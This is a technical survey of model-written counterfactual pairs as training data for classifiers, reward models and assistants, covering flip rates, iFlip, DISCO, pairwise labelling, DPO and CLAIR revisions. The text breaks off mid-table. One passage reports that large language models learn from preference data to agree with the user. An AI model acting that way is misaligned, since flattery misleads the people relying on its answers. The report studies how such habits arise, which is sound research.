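# Model-written counterfactual pairs as alignment training data, and the errors they pass on

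## Counterfactual pairs and why models are trained on them

A counterfactual pair is two texts or two images meant to differ in only one chosen attribute. Developers train models on such pairs to teach them which properties of an example should change their answer and which should not. The method began with language classifiers and similar programs, and has since spread to chatbots and the models that score their answers. In the early datasets, people wrote the pairs by hand or with simple replacement rules. Language models now write them in bulk, and the models' mistakes enter the training data.

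In a typical pair, the original film review complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. An editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, and left the rest alone. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected this pair and thousands more from paid workers in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*.

The target attribute is the property that the rewriter was told to change, which in this example is sentiment. The rewriter is the person or model that makes the edit, and the checker is the person or model that decides whether the pair is good enough to keep. The student is the model trained on the pairs that are kept. The two reviews form a label-flipping pair because they should get opposite labels. If the rewriter had instead changed "sports movie" to "war movie" and kept the complaint, the two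 reviews would form a neutral pair, and the student should give both the same label.

A student can label reviews correctly for good or bad reasons. The word "worst" is a robust feature because its relation to the correct label holds in new settings. A mention of sport is a spurious feature if sports films happen to get bad reviews in the training data, because they may not get them elsewhere. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, define robust features as those whose joint distribution with the label stays the same between training and testing, and spurious features as those whose joint distribution with the label varies. Kaushik and colleagues prefer a causal test, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on a word like "boring", which,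 as Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, may count for more in a review of a book than of a kitchen appliance. The word is spurious by the first definition because its relation to the label varies between settings, but not by the second, because changing it can change the correct label.

### What observed data cannot separate

Kaushik and colleagues trained simple word-counting classifiers on ordinary film reviews. The classifiers gave a high negative weight to "horror", "script" and "minutes", and a high positive weight to "romantic" and "lives", though none of these words expresses an opinion of a film. The researchers also trained five classifiers on reviews with every edited span removed, which left text that fits either verdict. Three of the five still labelled intact reviews correctly 58 to 60% of the time, compared with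 50% for guessing, and the other two did no better than guessing.

Feder and colleagues describe how this goes wrong. A research centre trains a program to find a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the illness is and in how their staff write, so writing style correlates with the diagnosis, and the program learns to use formatting markers as evidence. At a hospital outside the training set, those markers don't predict the diagnosis, so accuracy drops.

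It is tempting to think that enough data would fix this. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out what a perfectly trained classifier does with a spurious feature, on the assumption that the feature and the relevant content vary independently once the label is fixed. The classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a review is positive, are then the sum of two terms. One depends only on the relevant content. The other is

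λ(s) = log [ P(s | positive) / P(s | negative) ],

where s is the value of the spurious feature, say the genre. Take some invented numbers: horror films account for 10% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones. Then λ is log(1/3), or about −1.1, and a horror review whose wording is evenly balanced gets a 25% chance of being positive instead of 50%. Nothing has gone wrong in training. For data like the training data, 25% is the best possible guess, and a hundred times as many reviews would only pin down the −1.1 more exactly.

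In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models that learn from people's choices between two answers. Reliance on features such as length or flattery comes from the training distribution, so more comparisons from that distribution do not remove it. Matton and colleagues list habits that current large language models pick up this way, including agreeing with the user and preferring option A in multiple-choice questions.

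If every review in the invented example were paired with a perfect opposite, each horror review would appear once as negative and once as positive, horror would make up 20% of each class, and λ would be zero. Genre would no longer predict the label. A student that used only genre would give both reviews in a pair the same label, so it would get one wrong in every pair.

Neutral pairs also target reliance on spurious features, but they hold the relevant content fixed and vary the spurious feature. If a model relies on that feature, it will treat the two examples differently when it should treat them the same. Unlike label-flipping pairs, neutral pairs require someone to know which spurious feature to vary. An editor who makes a label-flipping pair by changing only the sentiment holds all other features fixed, including those nobody thought of.

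### The ideal pair and the real one

All of this depends on the two members of a pair differing only in the target attribute. In statisticians' notation for that condition, Y(1) is how a patient in a drug trial fares with the drug, and Y(0) is how the same patient fares without it. No patient can both take the drug and go without it, which Feder and colleagues, following the statistician Paul Holland, call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

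Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, carry the notation over to text. Y(1) is now an answer that has some attribute, such as a positive tone, and Y(0) is the same answer without it, identical in every other respect. If R is a model that scores answers to a prompt X, the effect of the attribute on the score is the average

E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ].

The writer of an answer wrote only one of the two, so a rewriter has to supply the other. Its version, Re(y, w), is the answer y rewritten so that the attribute takes the value w. The error that this brings into the score is

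ε = R(x, Re(y, w)) − R(x, y(w)),

and nobody can compute it directly, because y(w) is the very text that the rewriter was supposed to provide. No real rewrite is known to meet the ideal. Reber and colleagues find that language models also make off-target changes, meaning that they alter properties other than the one in the instruction.

For some attributes, the ideal counterfactual is unclear. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning American English into British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter counts as part of the locale. The film review has a milder version of this problem. "Wildest" is not quite the opposite of "worst", and it adds information about the scene that was not in the original.

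### From word swaps to paid editors

Researchers used rule-based programs to make counterfactual pairs before they used human editors. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Wu and colleagues wanted to stop language software from tying occupations to genders. One of their tasks was coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a model should link "doctor" to "he" as strongly as it would to "she" in the same position, but the models of the time did not. The researchers' program replaced each gendered word in the training data with its partner from a dictionary, then added the altered copy with its label unchanged, forming what this report calls a neutral pair. They named the method counterfactual data augmentation.

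Even swapping gendered words needed exceptions. The simplest version of the swap covered 124 word pairs, according to *It's All in the Name* (2019). The program skipped gendered words that referred to a proper name, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth", and it changed "her" to "him" or "his" depending on the grammar. With these exceptions, the measured gender bias of one coreference model fell by 66%, from 3.00 to 1.03 on the researchers' scale, and its accuracy score hardly changed (67.2 before, 67.4 after).

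In Spanish or Hebrew, swapping only the gendered noun produces bad grammar. "El ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) has to become "la ingeniera experta", with all three words changed. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that parses a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must agree with it, and changes their endings. It produced the right word form 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Across four languages, training on its output cut stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average. The program also regularly made one kind of error. In a phrase like "an engineer and a writer", it could make "engineer" feminine and leave "writer" masculine, because it could not detect that both nouns described one person.

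A dictionary can't turn a bad review into a good one, so Kaushik and colleagues hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They dropped the longest fifth of a standard collection of IMDb film reviews and sampled 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%. They accepted neither version for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

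Besides swapping adjectives, some workers put scare quotes around "realistic" to make praise sarcastic. Others turned a fact into a disappointed hope by changing a lost world that "is fantastic" to one that is "supposed to be fantastic".

In their main test, Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on one kind of review and measured their accuracy on the other. The classifiers included a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that processes text in both directions and was trained only on these reviews, and BERT, a larger network that had already been trained on a great deal of other text.

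| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM on originals | Bi-LSTM on revisions | BERT on originals | BERT on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 3,400, half of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The Bi-LSTM trained only on original reviews was 79.3% accurate on originals but 55.7% accurate on revised reviews, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on both kinds raised accuracy to 81.5% on originals and 92.0% on revisions. (The 81.5% comes from the study's results table; its introduction gives 81.7%.) The fairest comparison is with a model trained on 3,400 originals, the same amount of data, which was only 59.6% accurate on revisions. With 19,000 originals, accuracy on revisions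 reached 68.0%. Adding more originals therefore helped a little, but adding 1,700 revised reviews helped far more.

BERT had much less to gain, because it lost only about 5 points on the revisions, while the Bi-LSTM lost more than 23. The researchers suggest that BERT's pretraining may have included text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. The 92.0% may partly reflect the habits of the workers who wrote the revisions, since the same pool of workers revised both the training and test reviews. A Bi-LSTM trained only on revisions scored just 62.5% on originals, so the revisions evidently have regularities of their own.

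Reviews from other sources make a better test. On Amazon product reviews, the Bi-LSTM scored 82.7% after training on both original and counterfactual reviews, against 65.9% after training on the same number of originals alone. Nearly all the other classifiers and datasets showed a gain too, though later work found that such gains do not always appear. Even the method's inventors were unsure why they occur. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and Hovy (2020) concede that the original work drew only loosely on causal thinking, and they offer a toy statistical model to explain the gains.

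The second half of the 2019 study covered natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier that never saw the premise could still get about 69% right on SNLI, the standard dataset, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had used wording that hinted at the label. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise one sentence of each pair, keeping the other fixed, once for each of the two alternative labels. Other workers verified the results, and the researchers threw out about 9% of the data. BERT, trained on 1,670 original pairs, scored 72.2% on original pairs and 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Adding the revised pairs to the training data, with its size held constant,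 cut a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy on the original test set from 60.2% to 44.0%. The researchers wanted this drop, since the hypothesis alone should not determine the label.

### The same idea as a test

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound and therefore in meaning, to show which sounds matter in a language. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) built on that tradition to test models. A contrast set is a test example plus a few slightly edited versions, most of which have a different correct label. People who knew each task well, usually the original dataset's creators, wrote such sets for ten datasets.

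Models did worse on the edited examples in all ten datasets. BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on IMDb reviews, and a model at or near the state of the art fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic. Consistency on DROP, the share of sets in which the model got every example right, was 39.0%. The edited examples were not simply harder, since people scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, although they lost 3 and 7 points on two other datasets. Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but covers too few cases to confirm that it is right.

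### Pairs of answers and reward models

An assistant's answer has no label like "positive", so developers collect comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). They then use the scores to train the assistant or to choose among its answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. This loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so anything that adds the same amount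 to both cancels out. In a perfect label-flipping pair, only the target attribute is left to explain the preference. The two answers in a neutral pair should get equal scores. Moya and colleagues, who use a related method that trains the assistant directly on comparisons, call such a pair a tie and let either answer win with equal probability, which makes the average loss smallest when the two scores are equal.

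### When a model replaces the editor

Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each verification, for a total of $10,778.14, and workers took about five minutes to revise each review. Gardner and colleagues estimate that most of their datasets took 17 to 50 hours of expert work per thousand examples. These amounts are modest for a research project, but they grow with every pair. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, describe the move from this kind of labour to systems that find and replace influential words, and then to language models that produce the whole edit from one prompt. With a model as rewriter, the size of the dataset depends on the computing budget, and a team can get pairs for a new attribute by writing a new instruction.

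In 2020, Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the label, because this usually requires a model that can already do the task. Language models have since become good enough to try. The objection still partly applies, since a rewriter can edit only the features it recognises as relevant, and the student model then learns from that selection.

The kind of error also changes when a model writes the pairs instead of people. The final datasets of Kaushik and colleagues contain the work of 518 people, and when two of them revised the same film review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. Their errors presumably varied too, and varied errors act mostly as noise on a model trained on the pairs. Their edits did share some traces, since a classifier can often tell revisions from originals. A single model given a single prompt edits far more consistently.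 Reber and colleagues observe that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, nearly always corrects typing errors when it rewrites a text, whichever attribute it is told to change. If a team uses it to turn a thousand negative reviews into positive ones, nearly all the typing errors will be in the negative reviews, which adds a new spurious feature to a dataset meant to remove one.

Human editors can do this too. Feder and colleagues warn that annotators or automated rewriters told to avoid negation may settle on some other telltale device. But a model's consistency makes the risk larger, and its habits are harder to inspect than a list of 124 word pairs. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models write counterfactuals in six languages, and the same four types of error recurred across the languages. These errors limited how much a model trained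 on the pairs improved. Generating more pairs with the same rewriter would not fix such errors, for the same reason that more reviews could not correct the bias against horror films.

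## How language models write the pairs, and how often the edit fails

To make a counterfactual pair with a language model, a team chooses an example, decides which part to edit, has the model make the edit, labels the new text, checks the label, and filters out bad pairs. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a current method of this kind, called iFlip. One of the paper's news stories can illustrate every step.

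The story comes from AG News, a collection of news items in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. In the story, the mining company Gold Fields has won a legal appeal in its fight against a hostile $7.1 billion takeover by a rival, Harmony. A classifier labels the story "business", and the researchers want a version that the classifier labels "world".

The next step is to choose which words to change. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues lists several methods. A program can use word counts to find words typical of each class, split the sentence into phrases with a parser, or score how much each word contributed to a classifier's prediction. Many prompted methods instead leave the choice to the rewriter, as iFlip does on its first attempt.

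In its first draft, the rewriter replaced the takeover with an effort to "address international concerns" and mentioned the United Nations. The intended label was world, but the classifier that checks drafts still labelled it business, so the program had the rewriter write another. The second draft left out Harmony and added a worldwide discussion of mining and international stability. The classifier labelled it world, and the program stopped.

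The last step is to filter out texts that are garbled, repetitive or too far from the original, and a strict filter might well remove this story. Changing the topic required removing the takeover, but the edit also removed the rival and the date, and it is no longer clear what Gold Fields won. Wang and colleagues consider the second draft more complete and realistic than the first, but it and the original still make a poor counterfactual pair because so much besides the topic has changed.

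### Measuring a batch of edits

Validity is usually measured by the flip rate. For N examples, with xᵢ as an original, x̃ᵢ as its rewrite and M as the classifier, it is

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ M(x̃ᵢ) ≠ M(xᵢ) ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A stricter version counts only the edits that reach the target label y′ᵢ:

strict flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ M(x̃ᵢ) = y′ᵢ ].

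The two formulas agree when there are only two labels, but not always when there are three. In one iFlip example, the premise describes a girl pushing a scooter over grass, and the hypothesis is that the girl is outside. The target label was contradiction, so the rewriter moved her indoors. The classifier labelled the first indoor versions neutral and a later one entailment. That last label counts as a flip under the first formula and a failure under the second. The edit was fine and the classifier was wrong, but a flip rate can't show this because it always measures the rewriter and the checker together.

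Minimality is often measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, divide it by the length of the longer text, so that long and short examples are comparable:

normalised edit distance = 100 × Lev(x, x̃) / max(|x|, |x̃|).

Changing "The movie was boring" to "The movie was great" substitutes one word in four, which gives a score of 25 when the unit is the word. The iFlip study instead uses semantic similarity. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Neither measure distinguishes necessary changes from off-target ones.

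Self-BLEU measures how much the edits repeat one another. BLEU scores the overlap between two texts in short sequences of words, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. For K rewrites c₁ to c_K, self-BLEU is the average over all pairs of rewrites:

self-BLEU = [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ BLEU(cᵢ, cⱼ), summed over i < j.

A low score means varied wording. It doesn't mean that the edits are correct.

### The older generators

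Polyjuice (2021) was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained further to make eight kinds of edit, including negation, insertion, deletion and shuffling phrases. Its developers recommended about 10,000 training examples for each kind, and it did not label its output. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, CORE (2022) searched a body of unlabelled text for suitable counterfactuals and put them into a large language model's prompt as examples.

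Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used GPT-3 to write pairs for natural language inference. A parser split each premise into phrases. The researchers blanked out one phrase at a time and had GPT-3 fill the gap so that the premise would fit a new label. Nobody could know in advance which phrase mattered, so they tried them all and expected to throw much of the output away. A set of rules removed texts that copied the prompt, repeated the premise or hypothesis, or relied on common negation words. Then a second model, already trained on the task, computed how far each edit had raised the probability of the target label l′:

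Δ = p(l′ | new premise, hypothesis) − p(l′ | old premise, hypothesis).

The researchers kept edits with a large enough rise, then had people label 510 of the finished examples. The edits reached the target label 83.1% of the time, against 82.6% for the human-written pairs of Kaushik and colleagues. Both sets had already been checked, so neither figure is an editor's raw success rate. Self-BLEU was 0.23 for GPT-3 and 0.79 for the human editors.

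GPT-3 did worse than people when the target was contradiction. When turning entailment into contradiction, it succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for people. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 tended to add new details, which left the hypothesis neither confirmed nor ruled out, while people often used a simple negation. Negation is more reliable, but the student can learn it as a shortcut.

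### iFlip: draft, check and try again

iFlip begins with a short prompt that gives the classifier's current label, the target label and an instruction to make minimal changes. If the classifier assigns the target label to the draft, the program keeps it and stops. Otherwise the rewriter gets its draft back with some feedback, for up to five more rounds. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tried three kinds of feedback:

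- the classifier's confidence in its current label;
- a list of the words that influenced the classifier most, according to one of four scoring methods;
- a written critique of the draft, which the rewriter itself produces.

They also tried combining all three. They used film reviews, AG News, and the natural language inference dataset SNLI, where they edited either the premise or the hypothesis.

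The study compared iFlip with three other prompted methods. FIZLE makes a single request for a minimal edit. CGG also makes one request, but its prompt includes worked examples and the quarter of the words that most affected the classifier's prediction. Causal What-Ifs has the rewriter review its draft and revise it over several rounds, without feedback from the classifier. The table gives the flip rates for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the three rewriters, and shows semantic similarity in parentheses.

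| Method | Film reviews | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.7% (0.87) | 52.6% (0.69) | 30.7% (0.85) | 27.1% (0.94) |
| FIZLE | 92.4% (0.87) | 41.6% (0.71) | 40.2% (0.90) | 53.4% (0.93) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% (0.79) | 63.6% (0.46) | 37.2% (0.82) | 42.0% (0.90) |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6% (0.90) | 90.0% (0.53) | 56.6% (0.82) | 68.0% (0.86) |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.46) | 59.2% (0.86) | 60.2% (0.93) |

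Film reviews are nearly a solved case by this measure. Inference is not: even with up to five further attempts, about four in ten premise edits fail. (A different classifier also accepts fewer of the film and news flips than the one that guided them.)

The study's controls suggest that iFlip's advantage comes mostly from allowing the rewriter several attempts and stopping at the first success, and less from the feedback between attempts. With OLMo2-7B, the smallest rewriter, repeated attempts without feedback gave an average flip rate of about 75% across the four tasks. The average was 80% when the rewriter was given randomly chosen words presented as the important ones, 78% with the written critique, and 81% with the classifier's confidence.

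When the researchers made OLMo2-7B keep rewriting for all the rounds with confidence feedback, its flip rate on SNLI premises fell from 66% to 34%, because later drafts undid earlier successes. In one case, the model reached a contradiction in round two by replacing a man drawing in the dirt with a man cleaning a carpet indoors. In round three, it added the man drawing in the dirt back alongside him, and the label reverted to neutral.

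The extra attempts take time. On a single V100, an older Nvidia graphics card, OLMo2-7B needed 13 hours for the four tasks with confidence feedback and 35 hours with written critiques. AG News accounted for 7.3 of the 13 hours and 17.9 of the 35. With this rewriter, written critiques were no better on average than confidence feedback, although they were generally the best single kind of feedback across all three rewriters.

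### Validity against minimality

Wang and colleagues report that, on average, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% relative to the other methods, while similarity fell by only 4.95%. The results differed widely between tasks. On film reviews with Llama 3.3 70B, iFlip beat FIZLE on both measures. On AG News, the written critique more than doubled FIZLE's flip rate, but similarity fell by about a quarter, from 0.71 to 0.53. Changing a few adjectives can reverse a review's verdict, but turning a business story into a world story requires new subject matter.

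The best measurement of this trade-off comes from a neighbouring field. A self-generated counterfactual explanation is a model's answer to the question of what would have to change for it to decide differently. The purpose is to explain a decision, not to produce training data, but the edit has to meet the same two requirements. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on problems small enough to check every possible edit. In one, a model reads a person's age and level of education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could collect the model's prediction for each and find the nearest one that would reverse its decision. They then measured how far each successful edit had overshot:

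excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest edit that flips).

Here d is a distance scaled so that 1 is the full span of the dataset.

On the income problem, the models succeeded 97.1% of the time when asked simply for a counterfactual, but only 36.3% of the time when asked for the smallest possible change. When OpenAI's o3 was not asked for a small change, its edits were valid every time, but on a heart disease problem they overshot by half the span of the data. On a house price problem, when it had to raise the predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When o3 was asked for the smallest change, its overshoot fell to 0.02 or less, but only about 40% of its edits worked.

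To make a small edit that works, a model must know where the decision changes, whereas a large edit is safe because it lands well past that point. Mayne and colleagues found that the reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. In the 30 reasoning transcripts they read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own decision on the edited input. Explicitly telling it to do so raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

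iFlip partly avoids this problem by consulting the classifier after each draft. But it stops at the first success and does not go back to trim the edit, and a request to trim can backfire. When the researchers made OLMo2-7B keep revising film reviews with confidence feedback, the flip rate fell from 96% to 68% and similarity fell too, from 0.81 to 0.77. They found that similarity dropped faster after the fourth round, and suggest stopping at three or four where closeness to the original matters.

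If an edit is too small, the training example is mislabeled, because the text keeps its old meaning under a new label. An edit that is too large may have the right label, but it introduces more off-target changes.

### How the edits go wrong

In the simplest failure, the model returns the input unchanged. In the 2026 multilingual study by Wang and colleagues, this happened in an average of 6.7% of cases on a topic classification dataset and 2.1% on an inference dataset. If a team gives such a copy the target label, its training data will contain the same text twice with conflicting labels, but a program can find every exact copy.

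Bare negation, where the rewriter adds "not" and changes nothing else, is harder to filter because it is sometimes the right edit. Often, though, it produces an ambiguous text or one whose label has not changed. A Polyjuice edit turned "A dog is embraced by the dog" into "A dog is not embraced by the dog". In the dataset, the first sentence has a positive label and the second has a negative one. A student model would probably learn little about sentiment from this pair beyond associating "not" with a negative label.

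Other texts contradict themselves because the rewriter adds the new meaning without removing the old. The multilingual study describes texts that say an event happened and also that it was prohibited. The story of the man in the dirt got worse in the same way. By the fourth round, the hypothesis described him drawing outside while another man cleaned indoors, and it included the phrase "in total contradiction to the original scene", which the rewriter had copied from its instructions.

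Sometimes the rewriter edits only some of the relevant words. CGG turned a story about a Senate tax bill for manufacturers into one about research funding for innovators, but enough business language remained that the classifier's label did not change. FIZLE turned a report on an IBM supercomputer into "IBM Claims Tennis Crown", which described IBM as a tennis giant that had produced the world's fastest serve, but the classifier still labelled it science and technology. More rewriting does not necessarily help. Over five rounds, iFlip's rewriter added a packed theatre, a sunrise and a crowded beach to a text about a ballerina, and the label never changed.

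Rewriters asked for Arabic or Swahili also often wrote in English instead, though requests for German, Spanish or English text nearly always produced the right language. When Wang and colleagues removed the unchanged and wrong-language texts from the training data, the students' overall accuracy improved by amounts that varied between languages.

The last failure in this list appears only when the rewriter has to do the task itself. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues gave seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a problem to solve. They then asked each model to revise the problem so that its own answer would become a given target, and had it solve the revised version in a fresh conversation. One school maths problem has someone put 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, triple the weight with brownies, add 2 pounds, and double the total, for a correct answer of 16. Asked for a version with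 the answer 25, Llama 3.1 70B changed the first 2 pounds to 3. That gives 22. The model's own answer was 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

On these maths problems, the models' later answers matched the target 0% to 13% of the time. The models had to answer without showing their working, which makes such problems much harder for them. On short film reviews, the range was 42% to 99%. When the models could still see the original problem and the instruction to change its answer, they matched the target more often on maths, and one model rose from 0% to 86%. The revised problem was the same, so the extra agreement came from the conversation. A checker that sees the target label can be swayed towards it in the same way.

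Better prompting does not reliably fix these failures. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked the models to identify the parts of the input behind their decision and then edit only those. One model's success rate on maths rose from 0% to more than 70%, but another's fell from 90% to 47% on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people.

### Giving the new text a label

A rewriter that aims at a target label may miss it, and a generator like Polyjuice does not aim at one. Keeping the original text's label for the edited version is no safer. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* that adding "supposed to be" before "great" can reverse a review, an edit that some of Kaushik and colleagues' workers had used. The word "great" remains in the text and can mislead a classifier.

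In the multilingual study, most topic edits changed the classifier's prediction, but many left the true topic unchanged. Such edits are acceptable for explaining the classifier, but training a student model requires correct labels. The researchers think these errors help explain why adding the pairs sometimes lowered accuracy.

Balashankar and colleagues trained a second classifier for the sole purpose of labelling edits. An ordinary classifier sees only the new text. Theirs, a pairwise classifier, receives the original x, its known label y and the edited text x̃, and predicts the new label:

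y′ = h(x, x̃, y).

It can therefore learn what an edit such as "supposed to be" does to the label. In a later version, h also receives the ordinary classifier's predictions for both texts, so it can learn where those predictions tend to be wrong. The researchers had people label 100 Polyjuice edits, trained h on them, and used it to label 900 more. They also steered the generator towards edits whose labels were uncertain. They added all 1,000 edits to the student's training data.

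They compared this with two simpler ways of labelling the 900 edits. The first reversed the original label for negations and kept it for all other edits. The second used the ordinary classifier's prediction. On held-out negation edits of film review sentences, the student's error rate was 14.6% with the first method, 13.0% with the second and 2.2% with the pairwise classifier. A student that used the 100 human labels but none of the other 900 edits had an error rate of 4.5%, so for negation, adding the 900 edits with unreliable labels was worse than leaving them out.

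The pairwise classifier can also label kinds of edit it was not trained on. When the researchers removed negation edits from its training data but still had it label them for the student, the student's error on negation rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. When they removed negation edits from the student's training data as well, the error rose to 11.2%. Both tasks had only two possible labels, and the researchers do not guarantee that so few human labels would be enough for harder tasks.

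## Revised answers and paired prompts as training data for assistants

The pairs in the last section trained classifiers. Developers can also train an assistant directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023. DPO keeps the reward-model loss from the first section, −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), but computes the score from the assistant's own probabilities:

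r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the untrained assistant, and β is a constant such as 0.1. The score is above zero if training has made the answer more likely. For one pair, each training step moves the assistant's weights in the direction

β · σ( r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen) ) · [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ].

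The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. The factor in front of the brackets is a single number for the whole pair, which starts at β/2 and shrinks as training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Because this number only scales the update, what the assistant learns from the pair depends on the subtraction inside the brackets.

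*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of answers to a prompt with a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The rejected answer gives the number in Paris as two in one place, and the chosen answer corrects it to three. Both answers begin with the same dozen or so words. An assistant writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, so log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per word, and each term depends only on the prompt, that word and the words before it. The terms for the shared opening are therefore identical in both answers and cancel exactly in the subtraction.

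The first difference is that "we can use" has become "let's consider", which corrects nothing, but the training step still makes "let's consider" more likely. It also makes "3" more likely than "2", which was the point of the edit. It rewards a new remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and it penalises the question to the user that ended the original answer, because the chosen answer leaves it out. (Words that both answers share after the first difference cancel only partly, because the text before them differs.) All of these changes get the same multiplier, and the loss does not distinguish the correction from the rest.

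Accidental differences between the answers in a pair tend to cancel out over a whole dataset because they vary from pair to pair. The rewriter's habits do not cancel out if the rewriter always writes the chosen answer.

### CLAIR: prefer the revision

The restaurant pair comes from a method called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The assistant answers a prompt, a stronger model revises the answer, and the revision becomes the chosen member of the pair. In the 2024 experiments, the assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the reviser was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instructed the reviser to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which left about 29,000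 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways to make pairs from the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers by the assistant. The second used pairs of other models' answers, with the verdicts already in UltraFeedback, the public dataset that supplied the prompts. In the third, called Stronger Preferred, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer from scratch, and that answer always won against the assistant's. Stronger Preferred is the most relevant comparison here because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answer and the assistant wrote the losing one, as in CLAIR, but without CLAIR's instruction to change only part of the assistant's answer.

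The researchers measured similarity with Jaccard similarity and edit distance. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is counted in characters. The benchmark is MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which the untrained assistant scored 41.45%. The gains are in percentage points and come from the best of 18 checkpoints.

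| Pairs | Author of the chosen answer | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo, revising | 43.1% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 (APO-zero) |
| Judge, assistant's answers | The assistant | 39.1% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 (APO-zero) |
| Judge, other models' answers | Various models | 18.1% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 (APO-down) |
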